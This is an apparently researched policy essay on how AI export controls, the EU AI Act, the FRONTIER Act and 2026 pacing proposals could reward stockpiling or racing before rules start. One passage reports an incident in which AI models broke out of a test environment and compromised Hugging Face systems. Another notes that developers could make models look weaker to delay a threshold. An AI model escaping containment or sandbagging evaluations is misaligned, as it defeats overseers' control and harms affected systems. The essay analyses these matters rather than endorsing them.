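The evidence of a rush is stronger for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. On 2 December 2024, the US announced controls on exports to China of anything more advanced than a generation called HBM2E. Companies had until 31 December to comply, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis of the Chinese company Huawei's AI chips. (The Korea Times (2025) gives the date as 2 January.)

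Buyers had acted well before the announcement. In August 2024, The Manila Times (2024) carried a report that Huawei, the search company Baidu and several startups had been stockpiling Samsung's HBM since early that year because they expected US curbs. China accounted for about 30 percent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of 2024.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks directly, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement and the deadline. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values those 7 million at probably over $1 billion. If Samsung delivered the other 4.4 million evenly over the previous 11 months, it averaged 400,000 a month, and December's shipments were about 17 times that. The surge may have been less sudden, because Patel and colleagues say elsewhere that Samsung exported all it could over the whole quarter.

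Samsung could ship so much memory because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chip makers. Patel and colleagues also blame the US government and the press for signalling the restrictions many months in advance.

They put China's total from all suppliers at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. At that ratio, the 7 million stacks from December were enough for about 860,000 chips, or 16 months of production at the rate they estimated for 2025. The purchases delayed a shortage, but they still expected Huawei to run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025. They thought China's main memory maker, CXMT, could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips the following year.

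### Nvidia's H20 chips in 2025

Nvidia designed its H20 chip for China to stay within US export limits. In early 2025, Chinese companies feared that Washington would restrict it too. The internet companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked Nvidia for about a million H20s as soon as possible, ideally by the end of May, according to KrASIA. That was roughly a year's supply, since analysts cited by Fortune (2025) estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024, for around $12 billion.

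MT Newswires' *Chinese Companies Ordered $16 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (2025) puts Chinese orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more. Nvidia's quarterly revenue from China and Hong Kong had averaged about $4.3 billion over the previous year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x*. But this compares orders with completed sales, and many of the orders never became sales. In April the US government began to require a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. By then, Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth of the rush orders, according to KrASIA. Lim (2025) put the cost to Nvidia at $5.5 billion in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*.

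Companies had another reason to buy besides the expected ban. In January the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable AI model, and Fortune reported in February that demand for DeepSeek's models was driving the H20 orders. This demand can explain larger orders, but it explains less well why companies wanted a year's supply by the end of May. That timing suggests they had a deadline in mind.

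### How far companies brought purchases forward

Converting each purchase into months of normal supply makes the three episodes easier to compare. Normal supply is the average over roughly the previous year for the H20 and HBM, and the average for 2022 for lithography.

| | When | Months of normal supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lithography machines, delivered | July–September 2023 | 10 |
| Samsung HBM, delivered | December 2024 | 17 |
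| Nvidia chips, ordered | January–March 2025 | 11 |

In all three cases, buyers were front-loading purchases of hardware that they expected to lose access to. Buying an H20 in March gave a company no right to buy another in May, and no government had proposed to allocate future purchases according to past ones.

Front-loading also costs less than racing for a baseline. An H20 cost roughly $12,000, so buying one six months early, at 5 percent annual interest, cost about $300 plus whatever value the chip lost while unused. A company racing for a baseline might have to buy chips it would never otherwise want. The stockpiling therefore shows how fast AI companies can acquire hardware, but not how much profit they would give up for a larger allowance.

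Firms can act on a rule that may never come. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT expected the US to put it on a trade blacklist and stockpiled years' worth of chipmaking tools in 2024, but the listing didn't happen. This fits Costello and Grainger's assumption that firms respond to the probability that a rule will be adopted.

The clearest evidence of speed is for HBM, where Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in about a month. Nvidia's deliveries don't show how fast it could have filled its orders, because the licence requirement came before it had delivered everything the companies had asked for. In a worldwide race, companies would probably have to wait longer for hardware. Chinese buyers could get extra hardware partly because demand elsewhere was weaker. Samsung lacked Western buyers, and in 2023 ASML's Chinese sales offset a global slowdown in the chip industry. If all the leading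 developers tried to expand at once, they would compete for the same chips until manufacturers could build more.

### New restrictions in 2026

Another rush may have begun in 2026. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chipmaking machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). While the bill was pending, ASML's sales in China rose 109 percent in one quarter, according to Rochefort's *Les ventes d’ASML en Chine bondissent de 109 %* (2026).

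The increase looks smaller over a full year. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, compared with 29 percent in 2023. Its chief executive attributed the strong demand to investment in new Chinese factories and expected it to continue in 2027 and beyond. Each machine costs tens of millions of euros, so the timing of a few deliveries can also change a quarter's figures.

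Shilov (2026), in *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, reports that China has accumulated 270 ASML machines that could make processors of the 7-nanometre class, which includes Huawei's AI chips. The count shows how much capacity a new ban on sales would leave in place, but not how many machines companies bought early because they expected a ban.

The MATCH Act also tries to close a gap between US and allied export controls that has helped Chinese buyers. When the US restricts its own toolmakers, Japan and the Netherlands often follow six months later or not at all, and Patel and colleagues report that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. The bill would give the US Commerce Department 150 days to secure matching controls from allies, according to Tom's Hardware. That is shorter than the usual delay but longer than the month in which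 Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of memory.

The ban on servicing might do more to discourage stockpiling. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a machine that ASML could no longer service would be worth less to a company buying it in advance. People gain less by acting early when a rule also covers what they already own.

Governments can also limit stockpiling by giving very little notice. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that took effect three days later, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Data centres anywhere also need a licence to provide large amounts of computing power to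 companies based in China.

The department used an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public has commented on it. Alaska's fishery managers didn't have that option and had to finish long consultations first. But a short formal notice doesn't stop companies from acting early if officials or journalists have already revealed the plan, as happened with HBM. A company can't store rented computing power the way it stores chips, but it can rent more before the rule starts and keep the models it trains.

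### Extra time for existing models in the EU AI Act

Laws on AI models can also reward early action if they treat existing models more leniently. The EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does this in Article 111. The article sets separate terms for general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, and for high-risk systems, which companies use in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit scoring. The original terms were:

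| | On the market before | What Article 111 requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | Comply only if the design changes significantly after that date |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2026 | Comply by 2 August 2030 even without changes |

Developers of general-purpose models gained little by releasing them early. A developer that released a model on 1 August 2025 had two years to meet duties that applied immediately to a model released a day later. But the European Commission could not fine developers of new models until August 2026, so the earlier release brought only one extra year of protection from fines. Developers also replace their leading models so often that many would have little use for an old one by 2027.

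The extra time under Article 111 depends on when a model was released, so a developer gained no extra time by finishing a model before the cutoff and keeping it private. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the Act applies to models that companies have placed on the EU market, but it is less certain whether it applies to models still in development or used only internally.

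Release dates give no sign of a rush to meet the 2025 cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. If the extra time had mattered much to either company, that company would have had a strong reason to launch a week earlier. The evidence is weaker for updates, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model that its developer has worked on further as the same model, so an updated version might keep the original's extra time. Even a launch in July 2025 wouldn't prove that a company had hurried, unless internal schedules showed that it had planned a later date.

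The date can also be disputed, as it was for the battleship Mutsu. LawAI discusses a security incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and compromised part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI publicly released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, during the incident. According to LawAI, whether that model was "on the market" beforehand is a rather technical question.

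Companies have more to gain from releasing high-risk systems early, because the exemption for most of these systems has no end date. It lasts until the design changes significantly, so companies also have a reason to leave an old system unchanged, even when a redesign would make it safer. The exempt power plants that Stavins discusses pose the same problem.

In 2026 the EU gave companies longer to use this exemption. The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The Commission's original proposal also moved the cutoff for existing systems to the new start dates. Under that proposal, a hiring system launched in early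 2027 would qualify for an exemption it would have missed under the old cutoff.

The postponement came less than a week before the duties were due to start. Companies that had prepared on time paid for compliance at least 16 months before they had to, while those that had waited saved the money. That resembles the early-action penalty, although nobody received a smaller share. The postponement may also make companies slower to prepare for the next date. It is hard to check whether any companies hurried to launch before August 2026, because the EU's public register of high-risk systems depends on the postponed duties.

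### The FRONTIER Act covers existing models

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, has no general exemption for existing models. It applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only one of its main duties treats models already in use differently:

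| Duty | Who must comply | Does it cover models already in use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Yes |
| Register before developing or operating a frontier model | Large developers | Yes |
| Undergo independent safety assessments | Very large developers | Yes |
| Obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model | All frontier developers | Yes |
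| Publish a report on a model when deploying it | All frontier developers | Only after a substantial modification |

The safety framework and registration duties start one year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. A developer gains little by releasing a model during that year, because the framework must cover each of its frontier models. Until the duties start, it could operate the new model without a framework, but it could do the same with models it had released earlier.

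The duty to publish a report on each model gives developers a slightly better reason to hurry. The report must describe the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment. The bill sets no later start date for this duty, so a developer could avoid the report only by deploying the model before the bill became law, and that date is hard to predict. Even then, the developer would have to publish a report if it later released the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) or added a feature significant enough to require a new risk assessment. A large developer would have to assess the model under its safety framework in any case.

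Under the US House of Representatives bill, more past activity brings more duties. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it and its affiliates had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a very large developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A company with enough revenue that spends $300 million a year would total $900 million over three years and stay below the first spending threshold. At $350 million a year, it would reach $1.05 billion and have to comply. Companies just below a threshold therefore have a reason to limit their activity, while the leading developers are so far above it that a small cut in spending would make no difference.

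## What the AI pacing proposals of 2026 would reward before they start

The FRONTIER Act would mostly make developers register, report and assess their models. Other 2026 proposals would slow developers down directly. Supporters call this pacing, which the AI Futures Project defines as moderating when developers in a given country reach a given level of AI capability. None of the leading proposals divides a catastrophic risk budget by past activity. But each would treat developers differently depending on what they had built or bought by the day it took effect, which gives them a reason to build or buy some things early.

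### Four options and a waiting period

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project described four options for US regulation:

| Option | What companies would have to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | Stop improving frontier models, including those they use only internally | All computing power goes to serving customers |
| Compute minimums | Reserve shares of their computing power for customers and for published safety research | 70 percent and 25 percent |
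| Lag | Use only older models for AI research and development | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Risk cap | Keep their existential risk, as outside assessors estimate it, below a monthly limit | 1 percent a month |

The safety research has to be public because regulators would struggle to tell it apart from work that makes models more capable. A company that used the computing power meant for safety research to improve its models would have to share the results with its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

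The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, which needs almost no preparation, then move to either the compute minimums or the lag. It considers the risk cap the best option if assessors can do it well, but the slowest to set up. A rule that takes longer to prepare gives developers more time to act before it starts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable and instead outlined a law that includes a shorter version of the lag. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

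Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, if it began in January 2027 and covered every model improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exception for safety and security work. Lifland estimates that this would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout.

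### Where the 1 percent comes from

The AI Futures Project's 40 percent total corresponds to a cumulative hazard of −ln(1 − 0.4), or 0.511. Dividing that equally among three companies gives 0.170 each, and spreading each share over 18 months gives 0.0095 a month per company, or just under 1 percent.

The 18-month figure is the weak point in this calculation because it assumes full speed, while the rule is meant to slow development. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* allows up to 30 months, because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Over 30 months, a total risk of 40 percent would allow each company only 0.57 percent a month. If the regulator kept the cap at 1 percent and all three companies used it fully, the total risk would reach 59 percent.

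The AI Futures Project would also set the monthly maximum above the 1 percent average, because it expects less risk early in the transition than later. Gan's version allows about 1.6 percent. In that scenario, a company moving at full speed starts at about 0.16 percent a month and doesn't reach the limit until the fourteenth month, so a cap that began early in the transition would not constrain anyone at first.

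### What a developer gains by acting first

A pause would preserve the order of the companies on its first day. A company that finished a strong model the day before could sell it throughout the pause, while a rival that needed another week could not finish its own. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might front-load data generation by having their models produce training data and storing it for later. Chips would also help, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a company that pauses for a year restarts with four times as much.

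The compute minimums leave 5 percent of a company's chips for making models more capable, so a company with a million chips could use 50,000 for this, and one with 200,000 could use 10,000. Chips bought before and after the start date count equally, so buying early doesn't earn a company a larger allowance. But a company can always raise its limit by adding chips. Gan cites earlier research showing that rules limiting a ratio instead of a total can lead firms to expand. The incentive is fairly weak here, because a company must add 20 chips to get one more for capability research, although it can earn money from the 14 that must serve customers.

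The incentive to do research early is much stronger. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64 percent of its computing power to make models more capable. If that share were limited to 5 percent, one month of research before the limit began would use as much computing power as nearly 13 months after it. The paper proposes a 15 percent limit from January 2027, under which the month before the start would equal about four months after it.

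The lag rewards a company for finishing a training run early, but it also limits how much the company can gain. Suppose a nine-month lag starts on 1 January 2028. If a model finished training on 1 December 2027, the company could use it for research for a month, then would have to stop until September. If the model finished on 1 February, the company couldn't use it for research until November. Finishing two months sooner would give the company a month of use before the rule began and end the wait two months earlier.

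To have a model available for research on the first day of the lag, a company would have to finish it by 1 April 2027. If the government announced the rule after that, no company could rush to meet the date. A 60-day wait gives much less protection, since Congress would probably debate it for longer than 60 days. If lawmakers exempted models that already existed, a company that finished training the day before would avoid the wait.

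elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe another form of the lag, in which a company may use any model no more capable than the ones it trained a set number of months ago. This gives each company a different limit based on its own history. The company that was ahead nine months ago may use a better research assistant today, and its limit rises as its record improves. They also describe a freeze, which sets one capability level for AI research and so gives every company the same limit.

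An equal risk cap gives no credit for past activity. Past activity may even count against a company, because running a dangerous model that it trained earlier would use up part of its allowance every month. The company could still gain by hurrying, because the danger of advancing to a stronger model would not count against its cap if it did so before the cap took effect.

Each company gets an allowance, so a company can gain by splitting. Suppose one of the three frontier companies splits into two. If each of the four resulting companies still gets 0.95 percent a month, the total risk rises from 40 to 49 percent. If the regulator holds the total at 40 percent, each gets 0.71 percent a month. The two halves then have 1.42 percent between them, and the other companies each lose a quarter of their allowance.

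A regulator could prevent this by treating affiliated companies as one, as the FRONTIER Act does when it adds up spending. That would not deal with a genuine newcomer. If the regulator planned to list the frontier companies on a certain day, a smaller developer would have a reason to train a frontier model by then. The single-landing test in Alaska's halibut programme created a similar incentive. Under Amodei's plan, by contrast, a company near the frontier gets duties but no allowance, so it has a reason to stay off the list.

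Some rules would have no fixed start date. The think tank IFP proposes moving resources away from risky automated AI research only once a threshold is exceeded. Developers would then influence when the rule began, because they could speed up their work as the threshold got closer or make their models look weaker so that the threshold seemed further away.

### A cap based on spending at the end of 2026

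The closest of these ideas to grandfathering is in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's blog. One of several possible stopgaps Westover lists would limit spending on computing power for AI research to zero, or to 10 percent of spending at the end of 2026. The post appeared on 30 November, so companies still had a month to raise the baseline.

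If the regulator calculated the limit separately for each company, a company that spent an extra $10 million in December could spend an extra $1 million on research in every later month, or $12 million over a year. It would still have to pay for that research, so the extra spending in December would be worthwhile only if the research was worth considerably more than it cost. This limit was one example in a blog post's list of ideas, and companies had little reason to act on it.

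The same list includes a rule with the opposite effect, a ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research. The cutoff is ten months before the post, so no company could respond by training another model before the cutoff.

### Dividing the cap by past activity

A history-based version of the risk cap could keep the same total and change only how it is divided. In the AI Futures Project's example, the three companies share a total of 2.84 percent risk a month. Suppose the regulator divides this according to the computing power each company used for training in 2027, which was 50, 30 and 20 units. The figures below are percentages of risk per month. In the last column, the smallest company has raised its training from 20 to 30 units while the others have not changed theirs.

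| Company | Equal cap | Divided by 2027 training | After the smallest expands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest | 0.95 | 1.42 | 1.29 |
| Middle | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Smallest | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The smallest companies gain the most share from each extra unit. If a company used x units out of a total of X, one more unit raises its share by roughly (X − x)/X². That is 0.5 percentage points for the largest company and 0.8 for the smallest. The largest company gains less because its own activity already makes up much of the total.

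The difference would be larger between countries. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the US advantage over China in AI computing power at nine to one. If the two countries divided a risk budget in proportion to their chips, the US would get 90 percent of it. A small purchase of chips would then raise China's share nine times as much as it would raise America's. China would therefore have the stronger reason to buy, although export controls would make buying harder. It would also probably refuse to start with only a tenth of the budget.

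### Choosing a measure of past activity

The effect of a history-based rule depends heavily on what the regulator counts. These are rough estimates of how quickly a developer could inflate five possible measures, and how much danger that would add:

| Measure | Time needed to inflate it | Added danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips owned | Months | Low at first, higher once the chips are in use |
| Computing power used for training | Days or weeks | High |
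| Models released | Days for variants, months for new models | Low for variants, high for rushed new models |
| Revenue | Months | Low to moderate |
| Assessed past risk | Days | Highest |

New chips take time to buy, especially if every developer wants them at once. A developer could raise the number it owns much faster by buying the chips it already rents from a cloud company, which would add no danger. New chips could add danger because they outlast the baseline period. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of chips held back from capability work under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed.

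**Training compute** is faster to inflate because a company can move chips it already has. Larsen and Dean's illustrative company uses 19 percent of its compute to serve customers and leaves 7 percent idle. If it moved all the idle chips and half of the chips serving customers into capability research, that research would have 26 percent more compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models AI software progress as proportional to research compute raised to the power 0.45. By that formula, the added compute would make software progress about 11 percent faster with the same research staff.

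Most companies trying to add to their totals would presumably train better models, because a useful training run takes no more computing power than a pointless one of the same size. A company could also add to its total with pointless runs, which would create little danger.

**Counting models** would be easy to game. A developer could release the same model in five sizes, or make small changes and give each version a new name. A regulator could count only substantially new frontier models, but developers would then have a reason to release them before finishing testing. Developers would also argue about what counts as new, much as the naval powers argued about whether the battleship Mutsu was finished.

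**Revenue** is probably the safest of the five to inflate, since a company can raise it by selling more access to models it already has. Two companies could also buy services from each other, which would raise both their revenues without changing much else. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that accidents such as harmful health advice are likely to increase with the number of users. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much catastrophic risk a developer needs to run, because a laboratory with no customers could be close to building the most dangerous model.

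**Assessed past risk** has the worst incentives of any basis for dividing a risk budget, though it seems the natural one. Suppose three developers with similar models are assessed as running risks of 2, 2 and 1 percent a month, and the third has halved its risk with better safeguards. If the regulator divides 3 percent a month in proportion, the developers get 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 percent. Without the added safeguards, the third would have received 1 percent. A company in this position could raise its later allowance within days by switching its safeguards off.

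A company might also be able to appear more dangerous without changing anything. Westover argues that nobody yet has a mature method for assessing these risks, so assessors would rely on unprincipled judgments that regulators could bend in favour of particular companies. The AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe. During a baseline period, companies would instead want their models found dangerous, and could withhold evidence that a safeguard worked until after the cutoff date, when it would help them.

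### Records and guesses

Measuring training compute also requires reliable records. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job with its user, type of chip and hours of use, and that an independent auditor check the published totals. They would classify any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly all limits on AI research need such records, because companies could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The usual temptation is to hide work, but during a baseline period companies would want to report all of it and to label doubtful jobs as training.

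The records might also show which years are likely to count. Germany could not use 1990 as its base year for emissions because records were missing. If auditors began to verify AI companies' computing power in 2027, that would be the earliest convenient baseline year for a later regulator. A developer could work this out in advance, even if the disclosures had nothing to do with allocation.

For now, developers would also have to guess which measure an allocation would use. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht 2026) says the main obstacle to pacing is that no one knows what it means or how it would work. This uncertainty makes it risky to spend money on raising any single measure, but buying chips is relatively safe because a company that owns more of them can also train more, release more models and serve more customers.

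### Judging a model against its rivals

Under companies' own safety policies, past releases can already raise what is allowed later. Many of these policies use marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a world without it. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

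OpenAI's clause was one of the most detailed. If another developer had released a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own requirements. It would first have to conclude that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a similar exception only in an "extreme emergency". In October 2024 the company widened this to cases where a rival had passed, or would soon pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. (Anthropic has since issued a new version of the policy.)

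The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same dangerous help from another. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitive but doubt that companies can apply it reliably. A company would have to know what a rival's model can do and how well the rival protects it, and developers find both hard to judge even for their own models. Total risk may also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards, because more people use poorly protected models or someone combines two models to do what neither could alone.

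These clauses create a weaker incentive to race than grandfathering would. A company's release doesn't directly loosen its own policy and may loosen the policies of all its rivals, so a company would have little reason to release a dangerous model just to loosen its own policy.

The allowance can still grow without anyone racing for it. One company's release lets a second weaken its safeguards, which can then justify further changes at the first. Williams and colleagues warn that this could happen suddenly, after a single company drops its safeguards, or through many small increases in risk that nobody notices. If each new model could be 5 percent riskier than the last, the risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level after twenty increases. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the developer it compares itself with would slow this process, but OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards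 as that developer weakened its own.

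## Would announcing a history-based AI risk allocation speed up development?

No regulator has announced a history-based AI risk allocation, so most of the evidence on how developers might respond comes from the earlier cases. The last column of this table rates the evidence that people changed their behaviour because they expected a rule.

| Case | Share or ban | Cutoff date | How quickly activity could grow | Measured response | Evidence |
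| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU carbon allowances before 2005 | Share | Mostly past by the time governments chose it | Months | None | Very weak |
| EU cement plants, 2012 | Share | Future and known | Months | Output up 4 percent | Fairly strong, but from a running scheme |
| Alaskan sablefish | Share | Early date abandoned, later one in the future | One season | Owners up from 244 to 706 in three years | Good that some raced, weak on how many |
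| Phoenix Islands reserve | Ban | Future, with 16 months' warning | Weeks | Fishing up 130 percent | Fairly strong, but disputed |
| CFCs before the 1987 treaty | National share | Unknown, then past | Months | Perhaps 200,000 extra tons | Weak |
| HFCs in hot countries | National share | Future, known since 2016 | Months | Use down 7 percent in five countries | Weak and incomplete |
| Caps on HFC-23 credits | Share | Future, with at least a year's warning | Months | Perhaps 8 percent of credited gas | Weak |
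| Battleships, 1921 | Share | Past | Years to build, weeks to order | Four British ships ordered | Weak |
| Memory chips for China, 2024 | Ban | Future, with a month's formal notice | Weeks | Shipments at 17 times the earlier rate | Fairly strong |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Extra time to comply | Future and known | Weeks, by moving a release | No visible rush | Weak |

The cement plants, the Phoenix Islands and the memory chips show the clearest responses. In all three, people knew what they stood to lose, and they would lose it within about 16 months. They also had spare capacity. Cement plants were running well below their usual output, fishing fleets already knew the waters, and Samsung had memory chips that Western AI companies didn't want.

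Only the cement companies were protecting their share of an allocation, and their scheme had already begun. The fishing fleets and chip buyers were facing a ban, and what they caught or bought was useful to them regardless of any future allocation. Nobody has cleanly measured how much people build up activity to get a larger share before an allocation rule takes effect, though the Alaska case comes closest.

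### The argument and its premises

The argument that an announcement would speed up dangerous AI development has five premises:

1. Developers expect the rule, and expect past activity to count.
2. A larger allowance would be worth a lot to them.
3. They can expand the activity that counts before the cutoff date.
4. They are not already expanding it as fast as they can.
5. The extra activity is dangerous.

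If all five are true, the announcement would add to catastrophic risk before the budget began to limit it. Each could also be only partly true, so the added risk could be small.

### Whether developers would believe the announcement

A developer would have to guess how likely the rule was and when it would start. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's pacing proposal, one reader estimated that an enforceable US rule was four to six years away, because Congress would have to pass a law and fund an agency, which would then need 12 to 24 months to write the rule. Another reader replied that in an emergency Congress can go from a draft to a signed law within days, as it did after the attacks of September 2001. These are only blog comments, but they show how far apart reasonable guesses could be.

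In Costello and Grainger's model, a developer's incentive to build up activity scales with its guess about whether and when the rule will start. Suppose a unit of past activity will earn an allowance worth $100, and a developer discounts the future by 10 percent a year. If the developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the rule will start in five years, that unit is worth about $12 today. If Congress has already passed the rule and it starts in a year, the unit is worth $91. A speech in favour of the principle would therefore have much less effect than a bill with a formula and a cutoff date.

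A long wait could also make the allowance useless, because a developer that expects the race to be over before the rule starts has no reason to build up a record. The AI Futures Project's own model forecasts that AI will fully automate coding in June 2028.

### What a larger allowance would be worth

A larger allowance has value only if the limit would otherwise hold a developer back. It then saves time, and Gan's model of competing labs gives a rough way to price that time, although it doesn't cover allocation by past activity. In the model, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival to a commercial prize by about 1.08. If a lab is m months ahead of two rivals that are level with each other, its chance of winning is

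e^(0.075m) / (e^(0.075m) + 2).

With no lead, a lab's chance of winning is one in three. A three-month lead raises it to 39 percent, and a one-year lead raises it to 55 percent. Gan assumes that the prize is worth three times what a lab keeps if it loses. A three-month lead would therefore raise the expected value of the lab's stake by about 8 percent, and a one-year lead would raise it by a third, before counting any change in the risk of catastrophe. For a company worth $500 billion, an 8 percent increase is $40 billion.

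A lab that wanted such a lead, or wanted to avoid falling behind, could probably increase its recorded activity in time, because it can move chips into training within days or weeks and buy more within months.

### The objection that developers already race

The best reason to expect a small effect is that frontier developers are already racing. The reward for arriving first is enormous, and the supply of chips, electricity and skilled staff limits how much faster they can go. A company that already puts every available chip into its best research cannot respond to another incentive.

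Economic models make it plausible that competition alone can push developers this far. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume that firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed. Once there are enough firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

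Dziuda explains in an interview with her policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result by treating AGI as an investment that firms can make now or later. Under some conditions, competition forces them to invest and deploy as quickly as possible even though they expect to lose money.

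Gan's model helps show how much faster developers could still go. Each of three labs devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety, chooses a fixed share of up to 95 percent for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. The contest is more decisive when a head start does more to improve a lab's odds of winning.

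| What the labs face | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06 percent | 69 | 6 percent |
| A contest half as decisive | 8 percent | 29.4 | 49 percent |
| The baseline contest | 50 percent | 18 | 75 percent |
| A contest twice as decisive | 95 percent | 14.6 | 81 percent |

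Rewarding past activity would work much like making the contest more decisive, because both reward a lab for getting ahead. Compared with the baseline scenario, the strongest possible response shortens takeoff by 3.4 months and adds 6 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The labs nearly double their research computing power, but Gan assumes that this makes research only 38 percent faster. If they devoted 95 percent of their computing power to research only during a 12-month baseline period at the start of takeoff, then returned to 50 percent, takeoff would last about 15.5 months.

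These figures support the objection, but Gan chose the 50 percent starting point and then set the strength of the contest to produce it. Labs that were holding back would have much more room to speed up. Moving from 8 to 50 percent shortens takeoff by 11.4 months and adds 26 percentage points to the risk. A history-based allocation would therefore do the most harm if a government announced it after developers had already begun to slow down.

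### Whether developers that had slowed down would start racing

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when two profit-seeking firms can hold back without a government rule. Each firm can choose any speed from a complete pause to the maximum. Safety improves at a fixed rate, and a disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Both firms race if the danger is low and pace themselves if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

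Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single constant rate, the effective hazard. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety do at least as well by pacing together as by racing together if

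effective hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

If α is 10 percent a year, β is 6 percent and safety moves at half speed, pacing is the better joint choice when the hazard is at least 2 percent a year.

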